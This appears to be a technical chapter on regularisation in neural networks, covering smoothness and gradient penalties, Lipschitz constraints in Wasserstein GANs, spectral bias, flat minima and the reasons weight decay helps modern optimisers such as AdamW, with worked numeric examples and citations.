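Since no preference among functions works on all data, a designer has to assume something about the data at hand. A common assumption is that the right function is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar outputs. Smoothness is a property of the function rather than the weights, so two networks that compute the same function get the same roughness penalty, even if one has much larger weights and therefore a much larger L2 penalty.

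### Penalising fast oscillations

The classical roughness penalty for a function f of one input is the integral of a squared derivative, often the second:

$$\Omega(f)=\int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

It is zero for every straight line, however steep, and large for a function that keeps bending back and forth.

Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves, shows what such a penalty does. (The frequency of a wave is how fast it oscillates as the input changes, and has nothing to do with how often a unit in a network fires.) Girosi, Jones and Poggio (1995), in *Regularization Theory and Neural Networks Architectures*, call one function smoother than another if it has less energy at high frequencies. Their general penalty is

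$$\Omega(f)=\int \frac{|\tilde f(s)|^2}{\tilde G(s)}\,ds$$

where |f̃(s)|² is the energy of f at frequency s, and G̃(s) is a positive function that falls to zero as s grows. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so the squared second derivative corresponds to G̃(s) = 1/s⁴, apart from a constant.

Take a slow wave, sin(2πx), and a fast one, sin(20πx), both with amplitude 1, on the interval from 0 to 1.

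| Penalty | Slow wave | Fast wave | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral of f² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integral of (f′)² | 19.7 | 1,974 | 100 |
| Integral of (f″)² | 779 | 7.8 million | 10,000 |

Suppose the target is the sum of the two waves, and the data are dense and evenly spaced. Minimising the squared error plus λ times the second-derivative penalty multiplies a wave of frequency ω (in radians) by 1/(1 + λω⁴). With λ = 0.000001, the fit keeps 99.8% of the slow wave and 6% of the fast one. A first-derivative penalty strong enough to cut the fast wave to 6% keeps only 87% of the slow one. If the fast wave is noise, the second derivative is the better choice, but assuming that the function is smooth isn't enough to determine which derivative to use.

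Girosi and colleagues supply the missing detail with a prior over functions proportional to e^(−αΩ). The same steps that turned a Gaussian prior on weights into L2 then give λ = 2σ²α, where σ² is the noise variance. This prior is a Gaussian process in which each wave has an independent Gaussian amplitude with variance proportional to G̃(s). With the second-derivative penalty, the expected size of a wave falls as 1/s², so a designer who accepts the prior expects the fast wave to be a hundredth the size of the slow one. The designer can check this belief more easily than one about weights, by measuring the spectrum of similar data.

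The penalty also determines the form of the best function. Girosi and colleagues show that this function is a weighted sum of copies of one function G, each centred on a training input, sometimes with a polynomial added. G is the Fourier transform of G̃. A first-derivative penalty gives straight segments joined at the data points, a second-derivative penalty gives cubic splines, and a penalty that grows exponentially with s² gives Gaussian bumps. Girosi and colleagues derived several one-hidden-layer networks this way, but not the standard network of the time, which used S-shaped (sigmoid) units.

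One of their experiments shows that requiring a model to be smooth does little by itself to determine how well it predicts. They fitted two models made of smooth Gaussian functions to 20 points from a surface. One used round bumps, and the other added a function of x to a function of y. When the true surface was itself such a sum, the additive model had a test error of 0.000007, compared with 0.012 for the round bumps. When the true surface was a diagonal wave, the additive model's error was 68, compared with 0.004 for the round bumps.

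### Noise that acts as a penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derives a smoothness penalty from something a designer does to the data. Before each training step, add random noise ξ with mean zero and variance η² to the input x, and leave the target y alone. For small noise,

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi f'(x)+\tfrac12\xi^2 f''(x)$$

Squaring the error and averaging over the noise removes the terms with a single ξ, since they average to zero, and replaces ξ² with η²:

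$$(f(x)-y)^2+\eta^2 f'(x)^2+\eta^2\,(f(x)-y)\,f''(x)$$

Bishop drops the last term because, at the minimum, f(x) differs from the average target at x only by order η², so the term averages to order η⁴. This leaves the ordinary misfit plus a penalty on the squared slope, with coefficient η². With several inputs, the squared slope becomes the squared length of the gradient, the list of slopes, one for each input direction.

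In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the list of weights, and the result is exact. Adding input noise of variance η² is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty with λ = η² to the average loss. In the example with two identical thermometers, λ = 2 halved both weights. Noise of variance 2 on each reading would have had the same effect, but that variance is large, at twice the readings' mean square of 1.

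The noise also removes the dependence on units. If the second thermometer's unit is half as large, its readings and its noise both double, so the penalty becomes η²(w₁² + 4w₂²). The best perfect fit is then (1, 0.5), which gives the two thermometers equal influence, as before.

The size of the noise fixes the coefficient, so the penalty is as well justified as the noise. For example, if thermometers will be less accurate in use than during data collection, and the variance of the extra error is known, then λ is known too. If the designer adds noise only because it improves validation scores, η is another coefficient to tune.

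However, a term can be close to zero at a point and still shift the minimum, so dropping the last term can change the result. Suppose the target is a sine wave of frequency ω and the inputs cover whole periods evenly. Training with Gaussian noise multiplies the wave by e^(−η²ω²/2), and the gradient penalty with λ = η² multiplies it by 1/(1 + η²ω²). For small noise, the penalty shrinks the wave by about twice as much. With η = 0.01, the fast wave from the table keeps 82% of its amplitude under noise and 72% under the penalty. The noise does produce a preference for smaller slopes, but the exact coefficient depends on the function and the inputs.

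The form of the penalty also depends on the misfit. For a classifier with output probability f and a cross-entropy misfit, Bishop's argument gives the squared gradient of f divided by f(1 − f). A given slope then adds about 25 times as much to the penalty at f = 0.99 as at f = 0.5.

### Limits on sensitivity

Designers now use several methods related to this penalty. For a network with many outputs, the slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input. A Jacobian penalty is often the sum of the squared entries of this matrix. A Lipschitz constraint instead limits the largest rate at which the output can change. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves.

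Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, are a good reason to limit the Lipschitz constant K. If the winning class's score exceeds every other score by at least m, and each difference between scores is K-Lipschitz, no change to the input smaller than m/K can alter the decision. With m = 2 and K = 10, the classifier is safe against changes smaller than 0.2. But this guarantee depends on the ratio m/K, and training can reduce a penalty on K alone by shrinking all the scores by the same factor, which leaves the ratio and the decisions unchanged.

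Finding K for a deep network is hard, so many methods control each layer separately. A linear layer's K is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and the product of the layers' norms is an upper limit on the whole network's K. This limit can exceed the true K. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has norm 2 and the limit is 4. Together, though, they leave the input unchanged, so the true K is 1. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by its norm, which sets the limit to 1.

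Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, show how such a limit can conflict with the task. They trained a four-layer network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. With spectral normalisation at K = 1, the network fitted the data poorly. It fitted much better when they raised K to 10 or enlarged the data's coordinates. A gradient penalty applied only around the training data let the network separate the crescents, because the function could still change quickly elsewhere.

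These constraints also interact with the optimiser. Rosca and colleagues trained two classifiers of handwritten digits with different learning rates and no penalty. The classifiers had the same test accuracy but differed in smoothness throughout training, so a constraint of a given strength would have restricted one more than the other. They conclude that definitions of smoothness should take account of the data and the task. The usual distance between inputs suits images especially poorly, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels can produce a large distance from the original without changing what it shows.

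### The gradient penalty in Wasserstein GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce realistic data, using a second network that tries to tell real data from generated data. In the Wasserstein version, this second network, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions: the least total movement that would turn one into the other. A theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein expresses the distance as

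$$W=\max_{D\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[D(x)]\Big)$$

The constraint is part of the definition here. Without it, the critic could make the difference as large as it liked by scaling up its scores. The original method kept every weight within a fixed range, which tended to produce very simple critics. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced this with a penalty:

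$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\big]$$

A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient has length at most 1 everywhere. The theory therefore determines the quantity to penalise, which is the gradient's length, and the threshold of 1, but not the rest of the formula.

Gulrajani and colleagues sample x̂ on straight lines between randomly paired real and generated points, since checking the gradient everywhere is impossible. They point out that an optimal critic has a gradient of length 1 along lines joining optimally matched points. But random pairs are usually not optimal matches. The penalty also pushes the gradient's length up to 1 when it is smaller, which the constraint doesn't require. They justify this by saying that an optimal critic has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere on the data anyway, and that this two-sided penalty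 did slightly better in early tests, which they "don't investigate … fully".

Suppose the real points are at 0 and 3 on a line, and the generated points are at 1 and 4. The distance W is 1, since each generated point has to move by 1. An optimal critic has slope −1 from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, but it can have any slope from −1 to 1 between 1 and 3. Pairing the real point at 3 with the generated point at 1 puts x̂ in this gap. The two-sided penalty there is λ for both a flat critic and one with slope 2, even though only the flat one is allowed in theory.

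Theory doesn't determine λ either. The paper used λ = 10 throughout because it worked well. With one real point and one generated point a distance d apart, the critic's best slope is 1 + d/(2λ), which meets the constraint exactly only as λ goes to infinity. With λ = 10, the slope is 1.05 when d = 1 and 1.5 when d = 10.

The penalty worked very well in practice. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet images. At a medium threshold for image quality, 147 succeeded only with their method, none succeeded only with the standard GAN objective, and 42 succeeded with both. Later papers disputed the penalty's arbitrary design choices. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) reported that a one-sided penalty, which acts only when the gradient exceeds 1, performed better and was less sensitive to λ. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein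 GANs* (2018) objected that sampling along lines leaves the gradient unchecked in much of the space.

It is doubtful that the gradient penalty helps Wasserstein GANs by enforcing the Lipschitz constraint. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, report that standard methods fail to enforce the constraint, while their own method enforces it and produces images of competitive quality. Rosca and colleagues note that smoothing the critic stabilises GANs whatever criterion they train on, including criteria defined without a Lipschitz condition. The penalty may therefore help mainly by stabilising training.

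### Networks already learn slow waves first

A smoothness penalty can also duplicate an effect that training already has. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) found that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts, a tendency known as spectral bias. The low-frequency parts of a trained network were also less affected by random changes to its weights.

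*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) explains this for very wide networks with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel splits the error into independent components, each of which shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the slowly varying components have larger eigenvalues, so they shrink faster. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the result to inputs outside the training set.

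Suppose a network learns a slowly varying component at rate μ = 1 and a rapidly varying one at rate μ = 0.01. After training for time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−μt) of each, so at t = 5 it has learned 99% of the slow component and 5% of the fast one. An explicit penalty that keeps a share μ/(μ + λ) of each, with λ = 0.2, keeps 83% of the slow component and 5% of the fast one. Stopping early acts much like a smoothness penalty, and in this case it distorts the slow component less. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop also found close similarities between penalties, early stopping and training with noise, though he recommended penalties for most practical applications.

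With longer training, the two effects differ. By t = 500, the network trained without a penalty has learned 99% of the fast component, whereas the penalty still leaves only 5% of it. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) likens spectral bias to a penalty on a smoothness norm, but a designer who wants to keep the fast component out permanently needs to add an actual penalty or stop training early.

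In some tasks, the fast component is the part that matters. The edge of an object in a photograph is a sudden change in brightness, and a shock front is a sudden change in air pressure. If f rises linearly by 1 over a width w, the integral of (f′)² is 1/w, which is 100 for a width of 0.01 and infinite for a perfectly sharp edge. A squared-gradient penalty therefore blurs edges. A network that learns to map pixel coordinates to colours also produces a blurred picture first, and a common remedy is to give it sines and cosines of the coordinates as extra inputs. Penalising total variation, the integral of |f′|, can also help. It is 1 for this edge at any width, so it discourages repeated oscillation without favouring a blurred edge over a sharp one.

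*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured the frequencies of functions that image classifiers learned on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that raised test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A good classifier seems to change little within a class and quickly between classes, and a penalty on the whole input space would discourage those quick changes. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* found that high frequencies are easier to learn when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface with a complex shape. For example, a function can oscillate quickly along a tightly folded curve while changing slowly in the space around it.

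### Flat minima

Smoothness describes how a network's output changes when its input changes, while flatness describes how the training loss changes when the weights change. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings that give nearly the same function and a similarly low error. Such a minimum takes fewer bits to describe because each weight can be specified less precisely.

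Hochreiter and Schmidhuber assume that the sender and receiver have agreed on an interval of possible values for each weight. They measure flatness by the size of the largest box of weight settings, centred on the trained weights, within which the output barely changes. If weight i can move by Δᵢ in either direction, the description length is −Σ log Δᵢ plus a constant. Their algorithm adds an approximation of this length to the training error, multiplied by a coefficient that still has to be chosen.

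In one of their tests, networks learned to classify points from 200 noisy examples, and the lowest possible error rate on new points was 9.27%. Ten networks trained without a penalty averaged 1.2 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained to find flat minima averaged 0.08 points above it. The flat solutions used one hidden unit with an input weight of about 30 or −30, which an L2 penalty would have discouraged.

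Dinh and colleagues (2017) object in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that flatness depends on how the weights describe the function. In a network of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. For a single unit with incoming weight w₁, outgoing weight w₂, an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The largest curvature at these minima is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. The predictions are identical, so this difference in curvature can't explain why one network generalises better than another.

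Dinh and colleagues prove that almost any minimum of such a network has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp by this measure. The region of low loss around every minimum has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat when flatness is measured by volume. They trace the problem to the description-length argument. Rescaling the weights changes flatness but not the KL divergence in Hinton and van Camp's bits-back code.

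The box code shows that flatness alone leaves out part of the description length. If a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the function unchanged. But ten of the tolerances double and only one halves, so the description seems to become 9 bits shorter. Repeating this eventually takes the incoming weights outside the agreed interval, and widening the interval adds bits that a complete code has to include.

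Dinh and colleagues make the same objection to input gradients, since preprocessing the inputs changes the slopes. Smoothness penalties therefore still depend on the choice of input coordinates, although they avoid dependence on the weights. A designer can sometimes justify the input coordinates by what they measure, as with the noise in a thermometer, but it seems harder to justify one scaling of a hidden unit over another.

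Several researchers have tried to defend flatness. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure that such rescaling doesn't affect. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) accepts that rescaling can distort simple measures, but argues that flatness acts like a wide margin, because in a flat minimum small changes to the weights don't move the decision boundary across training points.

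The dispute now also concerns sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. It minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights instead of the loss at those weights. In the one-unit example, a move of up to 0.05 can raise the loss to about 0.005 from (1, 1) and to about 0.25 from (10, 0.1), so the method's objective is lower at the first point although both points give the same predictions. In a real network, the method can also change which function training finds, so better accuracy doesn't show that flatness was the cause. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes a strong empirical and theoretical basis for favouring flat minima. But in its synthetic tasks, both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly, and the paper relates their sharpness to the geometry of the decision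 boundary. If a task needs a complicated boundary, a penalty on sharpness could favour the wrong function.

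## Weight decay and the gap between its textbook reason and its use

Weight decay, the most common penalty in deep learning, acts on the weights, so its effect depends on how they parameterise the function. Textbooks treat it as an L2 penalty, which the Bayesian derivation justifies as a Gaussian prior on the weights. The derivation is valid, but modern networks often break its assumptions because they are trained with an optimiser for which weight decay and an L2 penalty differ, and they contain layers in which the size of the weights has no effect on the function. Weight decay still improves these networks, so the prior can't be the whole explanation.

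### Two ways to shrink a weight

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient g of the misfit by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from each weight w. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)Σw² adds λw to the gradient. (The factor of ½ is customary here and keeps the formulas tidy.) The update becomes

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta(g+\lambda w)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta g$$

Each step shrinks the weight by a fraction ηλ, so weight decay and an L2 penalty are the same thing.

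Most language models train with a variant of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, √v. This makes weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Leaving out Adam's smoothing of the gradient, an L2 penalty gives

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{g+\lambda w}{\sqrt v}$$

Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed AdamW, which keeps the decay out of the division:

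$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt v}-\eta\lambda w$$

Suppose two weights both equal 1, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The misfit's gradient has a typical size of 10 for one weight and 0.1 for the other, but at this step it is zero for both, so only the penalty moves them.

| Method | Shrinkage, gradients near 10 | Shrinkage, gradients near 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with L2 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
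| Adam with L2 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Under Adam, the L2 penalty shrinks one weight 100 times as fast as the other. If training converges, it still stops where g + λw = 0, the condition for the MAP estimate. AdamW shrinks both weights at the same rate but stops where g + λ√v w = 0, as if each weight had its own L2 coefficient λ√v (0.1 and 0.001 in the example). These coefficients depend on the data and change during training, so no prior fixed in advance corresponds to them.

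Without noise in the gradients, g/√v settles at 1 or −1, and the decay can balance it only when the weight has size 1/λ. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AdamW as apparently minimising the misfit while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, though nobody has proved that it converges to this solution. With λ = 0.1, the limits are −10 and 10. As a prior, these limits correspond to a uniform distribution over a box, which is quite different from a Gaussian.

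### When halving the weights changes nothing

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a fixed spread. If a layer of weights feeds directly into one, halving the weights halves the layer's outputs, but the normalisation undoes the change, so the network still computes the same function. This property is called scale invariance.

If rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change the network's function, an L2 penalty on that layer can't favour simpler functions, because the same function is available with arbitrarily small weights. The penalised objective has no minimum, since halving the weights always lowers it. Interpreting the penalty as a Gaussian prior doesn't justify it either. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the function, and a Gaussian centred at zero makes all directions equally likely, whatever its width. Widths of 0.1 and 10 therefore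 represent the same belief about functions, which implies that the penalty coefficient λ shouldn't matter, but in practice it does.

Twan van Laarhoven explained why in 2017. If the weight vector is half as long, the same small change to it has twice the effect on the function, so the gradient doubles. A step of gradient descent is then twice as long and acts on a vector half as long, so it turns the vector through about four times the angle. The function therefore changes at an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With Adam, whose step size doesn't depend on the gradient's scale, the effective rate is η/‖w‖. Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, which keeps the effective learning rate high. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2019) listed this as one of three ways decay affects training. The other two concern optimisers that use the loss's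 curvature.

Because rescaling the weights doesn't change the misfit, the gradient is at right angles to the weight vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length after a step is

$$\lVert w'\rVert^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Gradient steps always lengthen the vector and decay always shortens it. Ignoring the tiny term in (ηλ)², the two balance when

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

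The gradient norm is inversely proportional to ‖w‖, so we can write ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖ and get ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ) at equilibrium. Making λ 16 times as large therefore halves the weight norm and quadruples the effective learning rate. Each step at equilibrium rotates the weight vector by about √(2ηλ) radians. This angle doesn't depend on G, so every normalised layer rotates at the same rate.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, checked this on an image classifier with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, which make the angle about a quarter of a degree. The layers' ratios of gradient to weight started out different, but quickly approached the predicted value and stayed there. Defazio conjectures that AdamW outperforms Adam with L2 largely because L2 under Adam doesn't balance the layers in this way.

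The same formula explains the problem in Defazio's title. Training schedules usually lower η towards zero, which raises √(2λ/η). In a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, the gradient more than doubled near the end. His remedy, lowering λ in proportion to η, removed most of the increase and reduced the loss. When Chen and colleagues tested it on a model with 338 million parameters, it reduced the validation loss only from 3.014 to 3.009. Whatever the size of the benefit, a belief about the weights gives no reason to change λ whenever the learning rate changes.

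Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) show in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* that each step of gradient descent multiplies the effective learning rate by exactly B/(1 + s²). Here s is the tangent of the angle through which the weights turn, and B depends only on the learning rates and the decay. If the learning rate and decay are constant, B is 1/(1 − ηλ)², slightly above 1. The effective learning rate then stops changing when s is about √(2ηλ), which is the balance derived above.

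In a small regression model that Amin and colleagues solve exactly, this balance is unstable. A deviation from it grows by a fraction of about ηλ/2 per step, and training cycles instead of settling. At Defazio's settings the growth is only 0.0005% per step, and his layers stayed close to the balance, so the instability may matter little in ordinary training.

Amin and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with learning-rate schedules that held B constant. Accuracy was highest at B = 1, and changing B by 2% in either direction reduced it by more than 20 points. Such a small change has a large effect because B acts at every step. With their decay coefficient of 0.05, their schedule lowers the learning rate gradually at B = 1, roughly in inverse proportion to the step count. At B = 0.98 the learning rate falls by at least 2% per step, so training soon stops, and at B = 1.02 it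 never falls below about 0.2. The gradual decline would be expected to give better accuracy than either. For language models, they checked only that the law describes training and did not test whether controlling B improves it.

### Language models that see each text about once

A model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, since every new batch works like held-out data. Developers of such models use weight decay anyway. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) investigated the reason by training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text for 50,000 steps. Training and validation loss were almost equal even without decay, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Yet the final *training* loss was lower with a decay coefficient λ of 0.1 or 0.3 than with λ at 0.

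Decay must have helped the optimiser get closer to a good fit. A trade-off between fit and small weights can't produce this result, because the weights that minimise misfit plus penalty never fit the training data better than the weights that minimise misfit alone.

To test whether the effective learning rate was responsible, D'Angelo and colleagues trained the model without decay and adjusted the learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched the runs with decay throughout. The loss followed the same curve as in those runs for all of training. They explain the curve's shape by arguing that a high effective learning rate moves the weights away from their starting point faster but also makes the steps noisier. The runs with decay therefore have a higher loss for much of training, then overtake the others when the schedule lowers the learning rate.

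This replacement worked only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that most developers use to save time and memory, the runs without decay diverged midway. In another test, with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, but training with decay remained stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented divergence but slowed training. Numerical stability is therefore a practical reason to use weight decay, unrelated to beliefs about the weights.

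*Stability* can also refer to the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent becomes unstable in a direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, and neural networks tend to train close to this limit. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, studied how decay affects small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with all 5,000 used at every step. With η and λ both at 0.02, an L2 penalty should lower the limit on the misfit's curvature only from 100 to 99.98, but in a fully connected network the curvature settled near 80.

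That network still trained at the edge of instability, and its loss kept rising and falling from step to step despite its low curvature. In convolutional networks, curvature still reached the usual limit, but decay damped its oscillations. Decay slowed the rise in curvature in both kinds of network. These results support the common belief that decay steadies training, but they provide little evidence about the divergence of language models in 16-bit arithmetic, which involves much larger networks, small batches and a different optimiser.

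Chen and colleagues kept weight decay but changed when it applies. Their method, cautious weight decay, shrinks a weight only if the optimiser is already moving it towards zero, so decay never opposes a step that reduces the misfit. Their analysis indicates that training then approaches a stationary point of the misfit itself, such as a minimum, and that decay only moves the weights towards smaller values among those stationary points. They trained a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and measured validation loss with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser.

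| Decay | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Standard | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Same share of weights, chosen at random | 2.82 | 2.73 |

Removing the trade-off between fit and smaller weights increased the benefit of decay. If decay worked through that trade-off, the benefit should have disappeared. It is hard to understand why decaying a random share of the weights at each step gave a higher loss in the table than both standard decay and no decay. On average, this amounts to a weaker standard decay, so its loss should have been between the two. The gain from cautious decay was also much smaller in the 338-million-parameter model, where the loss fell only from 3.014 to 3.006.

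### When the data repeat

When training passes over the same data many times, the network can overfit, and weight decay reduces its error on new data. The penalised objective doesn't fully explain how. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to the same final value. The runs converged to the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised objective, but their test errors differed.

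On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the test error depended mainly on the product of the learning rate η and the decay coefficient λ, and was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that decay stops the training loss from reaching zero, which keeps the gradients noisy, and that this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. This would be an indirect form of regularisation that needs a high learning rate as well as a penalty.

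Their abstract concludes that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", while their conclusion says "seldom". The weaker wording fits better with later work on language models that have little data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited training to 200 million tokens and placed no limit on computation. With the customary λ of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes. When they tuned λ as well, the best values were far higher:

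| Parameters | Best λ | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, validation loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that strong decay also substantially lowers the validation loss of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text instead of predicting the next word.

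A prior should prevent this kind of overfitting, and a stronger penalty did. But the best λ also depended on how Kim and colleagues used the trained networks. They got the best results from averaging the predictions of many separately trained models when each had less decay and more passes than a single model needed. That makes sense if λ controls how much each network overfits, because averaging cancels some of the errors. A prior is a belief about plausible weights, which wouldn't change with the number of networks trained.

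L2 can also favour some functions over others when two sets of weights multiply each other without a normalisation layer between them. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and fitting the data requires w₁w₂ = p. The smallest possible value of w₁² + w₂² is 2|p|, which occurs when the weights have equal size. Penalising the squares of the weights therefore amounts to an L1 penalty on their product. For two matrices, the same argument gives a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which are the factors by which the product stretches its input in independent directions. Like L1, this penalty can reduce small singular values to exactly zero, leaving a low-rank product that uses only a few directions.

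Attention layers in transformers contain products of this kind, and Saether and colleagues cite several papers that connect weight decay with low-rank weights. This preference for low rank differs from what a Gaussian prior on each weight suggests at first sight. The exact result requires an L2 penalty. AdamW's weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty with a different coefficient for each weight, so it may not favour low rank in the same way.

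### Does the best coefficient fall with more data?

The Gaussian prior implies that λ should be inversely proportional to the number of examples. An account of AdamW that involves no prior predicts the same thing. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, rewrite AdamW's update as

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w+\eta\lambda\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}\frac{g}{\sqrt v}\right)$$

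This is a moving average of the quantity in brackets over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, with older steps counting for less. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 that is 10,000 steps, and raising λ to 1 shortens it to 1,000. If the best average always covers the same number of passes through the data, doubling the dataset doubles the number of steps it should cover. With the learning rate and batch size unchanged, λ must then halve.

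Wang and Aitchison tested this with two image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet ranging from 80,000 to 1.28 million images. The best λ fell sharply as the dataset grew, while the best averaging time, measured in passes, changed much less. They found the same pattern in a 124-million-parameter language model trained on a quarter, half or all of a web-text dataset, although they had the compute for only one run per setting. They observed that the best averaging time stays roughly constant but did not derive this result.

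The two accounts also agree about how weight decay should change with the width of the network. The learning rate η is usually scaled in inverse proportion to width, so keeping ηλ constant requires the decay coefficient λ to grow in proportion to width. A Gaussian prior gives the same rule if each weight's variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which Aitchison considers sensible. Wang and Aitchison found that wider networks needed more decay, but both accounts predict this, so the finding doesn't favor either one.

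Changing the learning rate η can distinguish the two explanations. If η doubles, the averaging explanation predicts that the best λ will halve, while the prior-based one predicts no change. In D'Angelo and colleagues' image classifiers, the best results lay along a curve on which ηλ was roughly constant. Those networks were trained with ordinary gradient descent instead of AdamW, but the result still counts against the prior-based explanation.

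Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, provide the most detailed measurements. They tuned λ and η for 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and number of passes, using Muon and a fixed batch size. The datasets had 25 to 400 million tokens and the models 30 to 398 million parameters. For U different tokens, N parameters and R passes, they found

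$$\lambda\propto U^{-0.870}N^{0.398}R^{0.660},\qquad \eta\lambda\propto U^{-1.014}N^{0.273}R^{0.120}$$

Doubling the data cuts the best λ to 55% of its previous value, close to the 50% that the prior predicts. The best ηλ falls to 49.5%, even closer to the 50% that the averaging account predicts. Making 16 times as many passes over the data raises the best λ about sixfold but the best ηλ by only 40%. The averaging time is therefore much more stable than λ, though it gets shorter for larger models. When Baron and colleagues fitted the formulas only to smaller runs, the resulting settings worked better than those from existing rules in a run with 16 times the computation. The existing rules conflict. One makes λ inversely proportional to the data, another to the square root of data times parameters, and a third to the model's width.

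The prior alone gives no reason for λ to depend on R, because repeating an example adds no evidence. But the MAP estimate is the point where training would converge, and a run with few passes stops well before that. Stopping early already limits overfitting, so a designer can keep the Gaussian prior and still explain why short runs need less decay. The drawback of this defence is that λ then depends on the length of training as well as the designer's beliefs.

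### Which questions each account answers

A justification for weight decay should explain why to penalise at all, why to penalise the weights, why to square them, and how large λ should be. The Gaussian prior explains all four for a linear model with known noise, but none of them for a layer followed by normalisation, where the prior's width has no effect on the functions it favours. The roughly inverse relation between λ and dataset size is not a reason to prefer the prior as an explanation, since the averaging account also predicts it and explains more of the other measurements.

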